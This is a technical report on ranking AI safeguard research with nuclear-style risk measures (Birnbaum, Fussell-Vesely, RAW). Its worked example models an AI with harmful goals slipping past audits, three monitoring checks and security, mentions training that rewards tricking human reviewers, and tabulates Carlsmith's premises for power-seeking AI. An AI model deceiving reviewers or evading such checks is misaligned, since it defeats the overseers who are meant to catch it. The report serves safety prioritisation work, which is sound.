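# Ranking AI Safeguard Research by Risk Reduction: Birnbaum Derivatives and Finite Parameter Changes

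## The ranking task and an example risk model

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating the risk that a complicated system will fail disastrously. Engineers use it when the disaster is too rare to estimate its probability from past cases. Nuclear plants, for example, have records of pumps that did not start and valves that stuck, and a PRA calculates the probability of a meltdown from the probabilities of such smaller failures. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes PRA as covering both the probability of an accident and its possible consequences. Ranking safeguards by risk reduction mainly needs the probability, because the analyst fixes the bad outcome in advance and estimates only how likely it is.

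The method took its modern form in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of the method's two main diagrams, fault trees and event trees. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), agency historian Tom Wellock recounts that an outside review praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and that PRA recovered only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which involved kinds of failure the study had flagged. By 1982 the NRC's chairman was saying that PRA was important for setting research priorities, among other things. Here, too, the purpose is to set research priorities, in this case for AI safeguards, which doesn't require numbers as accurate as those needed to prove a reactor safe.

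### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree starts from one bad outcome, the top event, and works backward to whatever could cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the NRC's teaching text, advises choosing the top event carefully, because one that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable and one that is too specific makes it too narrow. The analyst then asks what would have to happen for the top event to occur, and asks the same about each answer until choosing to stop. The events at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further, are the basic events. When the aim is to calculate a probability, the handbook recommends stopping at failures for which data are obtainable.

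Most of the connections, called gates, are of two kinds. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it do. For example, a plant loses its onsite DC power only if both diesel generators and the battery fail. The event above an OR gate occurs if any one of the events below it does. For example, a valve may be shut because the hardware failed, someone closed it by mistake, or a test left it shut.

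A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that together produce the top event. Vesely and colleagues illustrate it with a reactor that draws water through a single valve, fed by two pumps. This system has two minimal cut sets: the valve failing closed, and both pumps failing. The valve and one pump failing would also stop the water, but that combination is not minimal because the valve failure alone is enough. The cut sets in this example can be found by inspecting a diagram, but larger trees need a computer. One tree in the handbook, with 299 basic events, had more than 64 million cut sets.

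The last step is to calculate probabilities. If the events in a cut set are independent, the cut set's probability is the product of their probabilities. The sum of the cut sets' probabilities approximates the probability of the top event. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur at once, but Vesely and colleagues say the error is generally within 10% when the top event's probability is below 0.1. The resulting formula, which calculates risk from the probabilities of the events, is a risk model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the same procedure to AI and produces results such as the annual probability of a specific failure.

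### The task

A risk model's parameters are the numbers it takes as inputs. A line of safeguard research, if it succeeds, changes one of these parameters. For example, better auditing lowers the chance that an audit misses a dangerous AI model, and better security lowers the chance of a breach. The ranking task is to determine which of several research directions, each represented by a change in some parameter, would lower the risk most in a fixed risk model.

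Most existing work on catastrophic AI risk cannot be used to rank safeguard research by risk reduction. Jackson and colleagues observe that this work remains mainly qualitative, with few ways of attaching probabilities to its scenarios, which makes it hard to use for prioritising mitigations. Writing down a formula for the risk removes that obstacle, but the standard measures that reliability engineers use to rank inputs give different rankings even for a model with four parameters.

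### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer trains and deploys one AI model in a given period, say a year. The top event is that a harmful action by this AI model takes effect. The numbers below are invented to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real system.

Training may produce an AI model with harmful goals. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes one way this might happen, in which training rewards outputs that trick the human reviewers. An analyst could split the event into causes like this one, but this report treats it as a single basic event. Audits before deployment may then miss the harmful goals. Once deployed, the AI model attempts one harmful action. The action has to get past three checks that all use the same method, unless a security failure lets it skip them.

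| Basic event | Parameter | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces an AI model with harmful goals | a | 0.10 |
| Audits before deployment miss the harmful goals | u | 0.40 |
| The first check misses the harmful action | m | 0.50 |
| The second check misses it | m | 0.50 |
| The third check misses it | m | 0.50 |
| A security failure lets the action skip the checks | s | 0.02 |

There are six basic events and four parameters. Each of a, u and s sets the probability of one event, while m sets three.

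The top event needs harmful goals AND a failed audit AND a way past the checks, and the way past the checks is either three misses OR a security failure. An AI model with harmful goals reaches deployment with probability a·u = 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. All three checks miss with probability m³ = 0.125. To get the probability of three misses or a security failure, add 0.125 and 0.02 and take off the overlap, 0.125 × 0.02 = 0.0025, which leaves 0.1425. Altogether:

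R = a·u·(m³ + s − m³s) = 0.04 × 0.1425 = 0.0057

That is about 1 in 175, and it is the baseline: the risk before any research succeeds.

The tree has two minimal cut sets:

- harmful goals, failed audit, and a miss by each of the three checks (probability 0.0050)
- harmful goals, failed audit, and a security failure (probability 0.0008)

Their sum, 0.0058, exceeds the exact figure by 0.0001, the probability that both cut sets occur together. The longer cut set is about six times as likely as the shorter one. Vesely and colleagues suggest sorting cut sets by length as a first, rough guide to importance, because when components fail with probability near one in a thousand, as in a power plant, each extra event makes a cut set about a thousand times rarer. The shortcut fails here because a check that misses half the time fails far more often than that.

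### What the formula takes for granted

The product a·u does not assume independence, because u is the probability that audits miss harmful goals given that the AI model has them. The probabilities m and s are likewise conditional on an AI model with harmful goals having been deployed. Given such a deployment, the formula assumes that each check misses the action independently of the others, and that a security failure is independent of whether the checks miss.

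The three checks share the parameter m, so their miss probabilities are equal and research on the common method changes all three at once. This does not imply that the checks fail together, but in practice they well might, since an action that fools one check has a good chance of fooling another built the same way. Engineers call this a common cause failure; the handbook's example is an operator who miscalibrates every sensor. If the three checks always missed together, the chance of getting past them would be 0.50 instead of 0.125, and R would be 0.0204, more than three and a half times the baseline. Vesely and colleagues warn that when every cut set has two or more events, as both do here, dependence can put the true risk far above the calculated one, and they use such results only for relative comparisons. Dependence can distort those comparisons too. If the checks always failed together,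 R would vary with m instead of m³, which would change the gain from a better checking method as well as the total risk.

Two further assumptions hold throughout. The first is that the structure of the risk model is fixed, so research changes the numbers but never adds an event or a path. This is a strong assumption for AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that AI systems can generate failure paths that no standard diagram contains. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers fault trees and quantitative risk modelling, among other techniques, but adopts methods that examine how an organisation controls a system and how everyday practice drifts. In any field, fault trees cover only the faults that the analyst found credible. A ranking from a fixed tree therefore orders research directions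 by their effect on the paths already drawn, and gives no credit for discovering a missing path.

The other assumption is that the baseline refers to one period with one AI model and one attempted harmful action. Risk figures mean little unless such terms are specified. For example, *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2011) gives typical core damage frequencies for nuclear plants as around one in 100,000 per year. In the example model, ten independent attempts in the period, each with the same 0.1425 chance of getting through, would raise R to about 0.031 without any change in the parameters.

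### Straight lines in the events, a cubic in the parameter

A function is multilinear if it is a straight line in each input when the other inputs stay fixed. Borgonovo and Smith prove that the risk in a PRA model is multilinear in the probabilities of its basic events (and in the frequencies of the events that start an accident, where the model has them). To see it in the example, give each check its own miss probability:

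R = a·u·(m₁m₂m₃ + s − m₁m₂m₃s)

No parameter in the formula is raised to a power, so with everything except m₁ at baseline, it reduces to the straight line R = 0.0008 + 0.0098·m₁. Lowering m₁ by 0.10 therefore cuts the risk by 0.00098, whatever value m₁ starts from.

Multilinearity is a weaker property than linearity, so the slope of 0.0098 holds only while the other inputs are fixed. Halving a also halves the slope, because a better check matters less when fewer dangerous AI models reach it. For the same reason, the combined effect of two improvements is not simply the sum of their separate effects.

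Research on the shared method, however, cannot change m₁ alone. It changes m, and with a, u and s at baseline, R = 0.0008 + 0.0392·m³. Lowering m from 0.50 to 0.40 cuts the risk by 0.00239, but lowering it from 0.40 to 0.30 cuts it by only 0.00145. R is therefore multilinear in the six event probabilities but not in the four parameters, since it is linear in each of a, u and s but nonlinear in m. The slope at baseline gives the exact effect of changing a, u or s alone by any amount, but for m it is accurate only for small changes.

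## Computing Birnbaum importance and knowing when it is exact

Birnbaum importance is the slope of risk with respect to one event's probability. Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed it in 1969 as a measure of how much each component matters to a system's reliability. He intended it partly for deciding which components to improve through further research and development, which is close to the ranking task here.

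### Definition and proof

The Birnbaum importance of an event with probability q is ∂R/∂q, the partial derivative of the risk R with every other probability fixed. It is also the probability that the event is critical, meaning that, given how the other events turned out, the top event occurs if and only if this one does.

Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, start from the rule of total probability. Either the event occurs or it does not, so

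R = q·R(1) + (1 − q)·R(0)

where R(1) is the risk if the event is certain and R(0) is the risk if it is impossible. Rearranging gives

R = R(0) + q·[R(1) − R(0)]

Neither R(1) nor R(0) contains q, so R is a straight line in q, and its slope is the quantity in square brackets:

Birnbaum importance = R(event certain) − R(event impossible)

The difference R(1) − R(0) equals the probability that the event is critical. Some combinations of outcomes for the other events lead to the top event whether or not this event occurs. They add the same amount to R(1) and R(0), so they cancel. Other combinations never lead to the top event and add nothing to either. The difference is therefore the total probability of the remaining combinations, in which this event determines whether the top event occurs.

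This last step assumes that the event can help cause the top event but can never prevent it. Engineers call a system coherent when this holds for all its events, as it does in the example. In a non-coherent system, the same event can do both. Shutting down an AI model, for example, might stop a harmful action in some circumstances and disable a defence in others. Suppose an event causes the top event in circumstances with probability 0.03 and prevents it in circumstances with probability 0.01. The derivative is then 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02, while the probability that the event is critical is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. Andrews and Beeson (2003), in *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems*, extended the measure to such systems by adding the two probabilities. Borgonovo (2022), in *Reliability Importance Measures*, notes that the derivative can be negative in these systems. The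 derivative is the right measure for ranking research because it gives the net effect on risk.

### Values for the example

If security failure is certain, every harmful action by a deployed AI model with harmful goals gets through, so the risk is 0.04. If security failure is impossible, the action has to get past all three checks, so the risk is 0.04 × 0.125 = 0.005. The difference is 0.035. Differentiating the formula with respect to s gives the same value, a·u·(1 − m³) = 0.04 × 0.875 = 0.035. This is also the probability that a security failure is critical, meaning that an AI model with harmful goals has been deployed (0.04) and at least one check would catch its action (0.875).

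Rausand, in *Component Importance*, notes that most fault tree programs use the subtraction. It needs only two runs of the model for each event and no calculus. The derivatives for all four parameters are:

| Parameter | Baseline value | Derivative of R | Value at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (harmful goals) | 0.10 | u·(m³ + s − m³s) | 0.057 |
| s (security failure) | 0.02 | a·u·(1 − m³) | 0.035 |
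| m (each check misses) | 0.50 | a·u·3m²·(1 − s) | 0.0294 |
| u (audits miss) | 0.40 | a·(m³ + s − m³s) | 0.01425 |

The importance of a is ten times the total risk of 0.0057. It can exceed the total risk because it is a rate, the change in risk per unit change in probability. Lowering a by 0.01 reduces the risk by 0.00057.

The entry for m is the derivative with respect to a parameter, not the Birnbaum importance of a single event. The slope of 0.0098 found earlier is the Birnbaum importance of one check. It equals the probability that an AI model with harmful goals is deployed, the other two checks miss and security holds. The entry for m is the sum over all three checks, 3 × 0.0098 = 0.0294.

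Rausand warns that the definition of Birnbaum importance cannot be used when components are dependent, for example because of common cause failures, since the risk is then not a function of the separate component probabilities. A model can avoid this problem by using conditional probabilities, as the example does with u, and the resulting importance is that of the conditional event.

An analyst who sets one event to certain also has to adjust the probabilities of the events that depend on it, as Borgonovo (2006) explains in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*. If the three checks always failed together, the risk would be 0.04 given a miss by the first and 0.0008 given a catch. The difference, 0.0392, is four times the 0.0098 that comes from leaving the other two checks at 0.50.

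### Why the least likely event in a chain ranks first

When the top event requires several events to occur together, the importance of each one is the product of the other probabilities. This equals the full product divided by the event's own probability, so the least likely event has the largest importance. In the example, harmful goals and a failed audit are both necessary, and their importances are 0.0057/0.10 = 0.057 and 0.0057/0.40 = 0.01425, respectively. The importance of harmful goals is four times as large because they are a quarter as likely.

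Borgonovo's *The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants in Coherent and Non-Coherent Systems* gives a simpler example, a system that fails only if all three of its components fail. The components have failure probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.3, and their Birnbaum importances are 0.003, 0.006 and 0.0002 respectively. The component least likely to fail ranks first, with an importance 30 times that of the component most likely to fail.

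The rule also covers some larger structures. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) shows that a component that backs up a whole group of others has at least as high a Birnbaum importance as any less reliable component in the group. For components that must all work, the order reverses and the least reliable ranks highest. Rausand concludes that, by this measure, it is best to improve the "weakest" component of a system without backups and the "strongest" component of a system with them.

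This is awkward for safeguards, because layers of defence back each other up. If a harmful action has to get past every layer, the layer that fails least often ranks first, even though it already works best. It ranks first because, when the other layers are weak, safety depends almost entirely on the strong one, and an extra percentage point of failure there adds a lot of risk. But the ranking is a much less natural guide to research. The 0.01 in Borgonovo's example can fall by at most 0.01, while the 0.3 can fall by thirty times as much, and eliminating any one of the three failures would eliminate the whole risk.

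Haugen and Rausand observe that an event's Birnbaum importance does not depend on the event's own probability, which they say may be regarded as a weakness. A ranking by Birnbaum importance compares the effects of equal changes in probability, whether or not research could achieve those changes.

### Exact for one event, however large the change

When only one basic event's probability changes, multiplying its Birnbaum importance by the change gives the exact change in risk, even for large changes, because risk is a linear function of that probability. Textbooks usually introduce the measure as a guide to small changes, which can suggest that it is accurate only for those. Haugen and Rausand, for instance, write that if the measure is large, a small change in the event's probability will produce a comparatively large change in the top event's probability.

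Suppose better audits lower u from 0.40 to 0.10. The importance of u is 0.01425, so risk should fall by 0.30 × 0.01425 = 0.004275, to 0.001425. Putting u = 0.10 into the full formula gives the same risk, 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.1425 = 0.001425. The calculation is also exact when a probability moves all the way to 0 or 1. Eliminating security failures lowers risk by 0.02 × 0.035 = 0.0007, from 0.0057 to 0.0050, and making them certain raises it by 0.98 × 0.035 = 0.0343, from 0.0057 to 0.04.

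This holds because the slope does not depend on the event's own probability and therefore stays the same as that probability changes. Haugen and Rausand count this independence as a possible weakness.

Borgonovo proves a more general result, which holds for both coherent and non-coherent systems. The change in risk between any two sets of event probabilities is a finite sum. It has one term for each event, equal to the event's Birnbaum importance times the change in its probability. It also has a term for each pair of events, which contains the product of their two changes, and further terms for larger groups. If only one event's probability changes, the terms for pairs and larger groups are all zero, so the change in risk equals that event's Birnbaum term.

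The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this multiplication in an index it developed to track whether a nuclear plant's safety systems are failing, or out of service, more than normal. For equipment that is out of service, the NRC training module *Mitigating System Performance Index (MSPI)* multiplies the change from the normal value by the Birnbaum importance of the matching event in the plant's risk model to estimate the change in the frequency of core damage. Once staff know the importances, they can update the index in a spreadsheet without running the risk model again. The estimate would be exact if only one event changed, but it is approximate for a whole system because the index adds up many changes.

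### The slope changes when other probabilities change

Borgonovo's 2006 paper classifies importance measures as local, meaning they describe a model around one set of inputs. For Birnbaum importance, the relevant inputs are the other events' probabilities, because each slope holds only while they stay fixed.

Improving the audits can change the ranking substantially. At baseline, audits miss 40% of AI models with harmful goals, and u ranks last. If research lowers u to 0.10, the importance of u remains 0.01425. The other three importance values fall to a quarter of their baseline levels, to 0.01425 for a, 0.00875 for s and 0.00735 for m, because a quarter as many dangerous AI models now reach deployment. Audits therefore tie with a for first place. A developer who followed the ranking would have neglected audits until they were already good, then made them a joint top priority.

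The error from adding up separate improvements can be just as large. Halving a or u alone removes half the risk, 0.00285. Adding the two reductions gives 0.0057, the entire baseline risk, but halving both leaves 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.1425 = 0.001425, a quarter of the baseline. For increases, adding the separate effects understates the change. If a and u both rise by half, adding the Birnbaum terms to the baseline gives a risk of 0.0114, while the true figure is 0.0128.

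The NRC's index has the same problem. Dube, Atwood and colleagues (2005), in *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*, tested the index on data from 20 reactor units. They found the linear estimate good for small changes, but warned that it is too low for larger ones when several of the changing quantities appear in the same cut sets. They judged that this "cohort effect" would seldom matter much, partly because large changes in several items at once are infrequent. That judgment is less likely to hold for a portfolio of AI safeguard research, which is meant to produce several large changes, often in safeguards that share a cut set.

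Errors in the baseline have a similar effect. If each check misses 90% of harmful actions instead of the assumed 50%, the importance of s drops from 0.035 to about 0.011, because a security failure matters less when the checks would probably have let the action through anyway. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, calculating the importances, and then spending most of the time finding good data for the events that matter most. This is sensible, but the importances come from the same rough estimates, so when an event looks negligible, it is worth recalculating its importance with different values for the doubtful inputs before ending data collection on it.

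### When one parameter sets several events

Research on the shared checking method also causes several changes at once, but the problem is easier to miss because they all come through the single parameter m.

Suppose the research lowers m from 0.50 to 0.30. Multiplying the derivative by the change gives an estimated risk reduction of 0.20 × 0.0294 = 0.00588, which is impossible because the total risk is only 0.0057. The exact reduction, calculated from the cubic R = 0.0008 + 0.0392·m³, is 0.0392 × (0.125 − 0.027) = 0.00384, which leaves about a third of the original risk.

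Improving the checks one at a time shows where the difference comes from:

1. Improving the first check removes 0.20 × 0.0098 = 0.00196.
2. The second check now has an importance of 0.00588, because the first check misses less often and the second is less likely to decide the outcome. Improving it removes 0.00118.
3. The importance of the third check has fallen to 0.00353, and improving it removes 0.00071.

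Each step changes one event and is exact apart from rounding. The three steps add up to 0.00384. Using the derivative for m amounts to counting the first step three times.

The error grows quickly with the size of the change:

| New value of m | Reduction from the derivative | Exact reduction | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.000294 | 0.000288 | 2% |
| 0.40 | 0.00294 | 0.00239 | 23% |
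| 0.30 | 0.00588 | 0.00384 | 53% |
| 0 | 0.0147 | 0.0049 | 200% |

In the last row, the derivative gives three times the true reduction because m sets the probability of three events in the same cut set. With five such events, it would give five times the true reduction.

The two ways of calculating the importance also give different results. The risk is 0.04 if all three checks are certain to miss and 0.0008 if none can miss, so the end-to-end difference is 0.0392, but the derivative at baseline is 0.0294. For a single event the two would be equal, because the risk is a straight-line function of that event's probability. Here R is a cubic in m, so the derivative is the slope at m = 0.50 and the difference is the average slope from 0 to 1. Neither gives the correct risk reduction when m falls from 0.50 to 0.30, because the average slope over that range is 0.0192.

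This can change a ranking without anyone noticing. The derivative is 0.035 for s and 0.0294 for m, so s ranks higher. A program that instead took the difference between the results with all three checks on and all three off would give 0.0392 for m and rank it above s. A reviewer therefore needs to know which calculation produced the figure for a shared parameter. For a change of known size, it is simplest to skip both calculations and put the new value of m into the full formula.

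### When a parameter enters through a curve

A derivative can misestimate the effect of a finite change in a parameter even if the parameter affects only one event's probability. Risk models often calculate that probability from a failure rate, the average number of failures per unit of time. With a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one failure in time t is 1 − exp(−λt), which rises steeply at first as λ increases and then levels off towards 1.

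Suppose the security parameter s comes from such a rate, with t equal to one year. The baseline s = 0.02 corresponds to λ = 0.0202 per year. Haugen and Rausand give the derivative with respect to the rate as the event's Birnbaum importance times the derivative of its probability with respect to λ. Here that is 0.035 × exp(−0.0202) = 0.0343. The curve is almost straight at such low rates, so using this derivative to estimate the effect of halving λ gives an error of about 0.5%.

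If security is poor and λ is 1.6 per year, s is about 0.80. The importance of the event is still 0.035, because it does not depend on s, but the derivative with respect to λ falls to 0.035 × exp(−1.6) = 0.00707. Multiplying by a reduction of 0.8 per year gives 0.00565. The exact reduction in risk is 0.00866, so the derivative understates it by about 35%, because the curve gets steeper as the rate falls. For the shared checks, the derivative overstated the benefit of research.

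A derivative with respect to a rate is also not on the same scale as a derivative with respect to a probability, because its size depends on the rate's units. Borgonovo made this point in a 2006 paper about the frequencies of events that start an accident, which Birnbaum importance cannot compare with basic events. At the baseline rate, the derivative with respect to λ is 0.0343 if λ is per year, which would rank λ below a. If λ is per month, the derivative is twelve times as large, 0.41, and λ ranks first.

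The analyst can avoid both problems by converting the rate into the event's probability before using the importance. Lowering λ from 1.6 to 0.8 lowers s by 0.247, from 0.798 to 0.551. Because only one event has changed, 0.247 × 0.035 gives the exact reduction of 0.00866, whether λ was per month or per year.

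## What Fussell-Vesely and risk achievement worth measure

Birnbaum importance measures the effect on risk per unit change in an event's probability, but it doesn't specify the size of the change. The other common importance measures are based on a particular change. Risk reduction worth (RRW) is calculated with the event's probability set to 0, and risk achievement worth (RAW) with it set to 1. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the present risk that comes from cut sets containing the event, which is nearly the same information as RRW on a different scale.

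Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined RRW and RAW in a report for the NRC. If R(0) is the risk when the event is impossible and R(1) is the risk when it is certain, then

RRW = R / R(0)

RAW = R(1) / R

RRW was intended for choosing which features of a plant to improve, and RAW for choosing which features most need maintenance and reliability checks. Vesely and Davis (1985), in *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, then applied the measures to several reactor PRAs and found that the systems, components and human actions that matter most for reducing risk are not necessarily the ones that matter most for keeping it under control. It is therefore normal for RRW and RAW to rank items differently.

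Fussell-Vesely importance takes its name from J. B. Fussell and William Vesely, who was also the lead author of the NRC's fault tree handbook. Karanta, in *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology*, defines it as the probability that a minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, given that the top event has occurred. As a formula:

Fussell-Vesely importance = P(at least one cut set containing the event occurs) / R

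### Values for the example

Security failure belongs only to the shorter cut set, which has probability 0.0008, so its Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.0008/0.0057 = 0.140. Without security failures the risk would be 0.0050, so RRW is 0.0057/0.0050 = 1.14. If security failure were certain the risk would be 0.04, so RAW is 0.04/0.0057 = 7.02.

The table gives the same calculations for all four parameters. For m, all three checks change together. The fourth column is 1 − R(0)/R, the fraction of the baseline risk that would disappear if the parameter were zero.

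| Parameter | Baseline value | Fussell-Vesely | Fractional reduction | RRW | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (harmful goals) | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | infinite | 10 |
| u (audits miss) | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | infinite | 2.5 |
| m (each check misses) | 0.50 | 0.877 | 0.860 | 7.1 | 7.02 |
| s (security failure) | 0.02 | 0.140 | 0.123 | 1.14 | 7.02 |

Audits tie for first by Fussell-Vesely importance and RRW but rank last by RAW, as they did by Birnbaum importance. Security failure ranks last by a wide margin by Fussell-Vesely importance but ties with the checks by RAW. They tie because every harmful action by a deployed AI model with harmful goals takes effect if security failure is certain, and also if three misses are certain.

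### Two quantities that share a name

The Fussell-Vesely importance of security failure is 14.0%, but eliminating security failures would remove only 12.3% of the risk. The gap comes from the 0.0001 probability that both cut sets occur together. Fussell-Vesely importance includes these cases because the cut set containing security failure has occurred. Better security would not prevent them, since the action would get past the checks anyway.

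Many engineers nevertheless use the name Fussell-Vesely for the fractional reduction, 1 − R(0)/R. Zheng, Tamaki and colleagues (2024), in *Development of Risk Importance Measures for Dynamic PRA Based on Risk Triplet*, give this formula under that name but describe it as the fraction of risk that involves the component's failure, which is what the cut-set version measures. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, a paper from the same conference, distinguish the two measures. They call the fractional reduction "fractional contribution" and note that others call it criticality importance or Fussell-Vesely.

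Bäckström and colleagues use a system that fails if any two of its three components, A, B and C, fail. Its cut sets are AB, AC and BC. When all three components fail, the cut sets containing A have occurred, but the system would have failed even if A had worked, because B and C both failed. If each component fails with probability 0.5, the system also fails with probability 0.5, and the Fussell-Vesely importance of A is 0.75. Making A perfect would remove only half the risk.

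They recommend the fractional reduction for setting priorities because it has an exact meaning and a program can calculate it by rerunning the model with the event's probability set to zero. This seems clearly right for ranking research, since the question is how much risk would go away.

The distinction makes little difference in a power plant, where failures are rare and two cut sets seldom occur together. If an analyst adds the cut sets' probabilities to get the total risk, the two measures are identical. AI safeguards may fail much more often. If each check in the example missed 90% of harmful actions, security failure would have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 2.7%, while eliminating it would remove only 0.7% of the risk.

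Mixing the two ways of calculating the total can also give a share above 100%. Haugen and Rausand give a common approximation that adds the probabilities of the cut sets containing the event and divides the sum by the risk. For harmful goals the sum is 0.0058, and dividing it by the exact risk of 0.0057 gives a share of 102%.

### Two ends of one straight line

Risk is a linear function of any single event's probability, and Birnbaum importance is the slope. RRW compares the baseline risk with the risk when that probability is 0, and RAW compares it with the risk when the probability is 1. The baseline point and the slope determine both of these values, so for a single event the measures are different ways of describing the same line.

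Write q for the event's probability and B for its Birnbaum importance. Moving from q down to 0 lowers the risk by B·q, and moving from q up to 1 raises it by B·(1 − q). Therefore

Fractional reduction = B·q / R

RRW = R / (R − B·q)

RAW = 1 + B·(1 − q) / R

For security failure, B·q is 0.0007 and B·(1 − q) is 0.0343, so the formulas give the same fractional reduction (0.123) and RAW (7.02) as the table. The same formula holds for the cut-set version of Fussell-Vesely importance when the total risk is the sum of the cut sets' probabilities, and it holds approximately otherwise.

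The slope drops out if the first formula is substituted into the last:

RAW = 1 + fractional reduction × (1/q − 1)

Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, derive this relation from the cut sets and note that several earlier authors had denied that Fussell-Vesely importance and RAW were directly related. The relation requires q, because events with the same Fussell-Vesely importance can have very different RAWs, but an analyst who has calculated either measure already has q. Van der Borst and Schoonakker (2001), in *An overview of PSA importance measures*, show that two importance measures are enough to describe how a plant's risk depends on an event. A report that prints four or five importance measures for each event therefore contains much less independent evidence than it appears to, and agreement among the measures does not confirm the results.

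The formulas also explain why the rankings differ. R is the same for every event in a model, so dividing by it does not affect the order. Fractional reduction and RRW rank events by B·q, Birnbaum importance by B, and RAW by B·(1 − q), where q is how far an event's probability can fall and 1 − q is how far it can rise. Audits have a small B but a large q, so they rank high by B·q and low by the other two. When all the probabilities are small, 1 − q is close to 1 for every event, so RAW gives almost the same order as Birnbaum importance and also tends to rank highly whichever layer of defence already works best.

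These links hold for a single event but not for a parameter shared by several events. For m, putting the fractional reduction into the formula for RAW gives 1.86, when the correct value is 7.02. Here too, the analyst has to recalculate the full model with the parameter set to 0 and then to 1.

The analyst also has to use the exact formula for the risk when the event's probability is 1. Laitonen and Niemelä warn that some PRA programs approximate RAW by setting that probability to 1 in the existing list of cut sets, without removing cut sets that have become redundant. For example, once security failure is certain, whether the checks miss no longer matters. A program that still adds both cut sets gets a risk of 0.045 instead of 0.04, and dividing by its baseline of 0.0058 gives a RAW of 7.76.

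### Comparing ratios after the baseline changes

Dividing by R is harmless within one ranking but misleads anyone who compares rankings from before and after an improvement. Laitonen and Niemelä, of Finland's nuclear regulator, show this with a water line that has one valve and one pump. The system fails if the pipe (failure probability 0.00001), the valve (0.0001) or the pump (0.01) fails. All three have a RAW of about 99, because any one failure makes the system fail, while their Fussell-Vesely importances run from about 0.001 for the pipe to 0.99 for the pump.

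They then add a second valve and pump in parallel, which lowers the system's failure probability from about 0.01 to 0.00002. The pipe's RAW rises from 99 to 47,400 although the pipe has not changed, and its Birnbaum importance remains 1.

After also improving the pipe, they make the second pump ten times more reliable. Its RAW rises from about 830 to about 3,300, so a threshold of 1,000 would move the improved pump into the high-risk group. They recommend plotting each event's Birnbaum importance against its probability instead. The two numbers do not depend on each other, and their product is the absolute reduction in risk from eliminating the event.

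The same thing happens in the AI example. Suppose research lowers m from 0.50 to 0.30. The fractional reduction for security failure rises from 12% to 42%, and its RAW rises from 7.02 to 21.5, mostly because the total risk is smaller. The absolute reduction from perfect security rises only from 0.00070 to 0.00078, so a reader who compared just the ratios might overestimate how much more urgent security had become.

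### Chains of necessary steps

Suppose the top event requires every event in a list, so that R is the product of their probabilities. Making any one of them impossible reduces the risk to zero, so every event has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, a fractional reduction of 1 and an infinite RRW. The events therefore tie on all three measures. Making an event certain replaces its probability q with 1 in the product, so its RAW is 1/q. Ranking by RAW therefore only sorts the events from least to most likely.

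Arguments about AI catastrophe often have this form. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) breaks one such argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that plan using an accurate picture of what power would let them do. His premises and probabilities are below, with the RAW of each premise and the total risk if that premise were certain.

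| Premise | Probability | RAW | Risk if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 1.54 | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 1.25 | 6.4% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 2.50 | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause very large damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 1.54 | 7.9% |
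| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 2.50 | 12.8% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 1.05 | 5.4% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. In a May 2022 note he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. He also reported that the original product ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and high values for the premises. Every premise has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1 at both ends of that range, so the measure is stable here but doesn't help rank the premises.

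RAW ranks the third and fifth premises highest. Research on aligning AI systems would act roughly on the third, and research on containing and correcting failures would act on the fifth. They rank highest only because Carlsmith thought them the least likely. Halving the probability of any premise, including the first with its RAW of 1.54, would halve the total. Which premise to work on therefore depends on how far research could lower each probability, which the importance measures don't measure.

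The ranking also depends on how finely the author divides the argument. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates it with three premises: such systems become feasible (65%), the safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and the deployed ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The total is again about 5%, but the last premise has a RAW of 5, compared with 2.86 for the difficulty of building safe systems. In the longer version, the three premises that roughly correspond to that last premise have RAWs of 1.54, 2.50 and 1.05. Combining premises produces one with a lower probability and therefore a higher RAW.

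Each of the six probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying them is valid, but this complicates the importance measures, which change one number and hold the others fixed. Research that lowers the third premise from 40% to 20% would halve the risk to 2.6% if nothing else changed. But such research might solve the easier cases and leave the harder ones, so that in the remaining 20% deployed systems would be more likely to seek power. If the fourth premise rose from 65% to 80% as a result (an invented figure), the risk would be 3.2%. The fractional reduction avoids this problem only in the extreme case where the third premise is certainly false, because the later probabilities then no longer affect the product.

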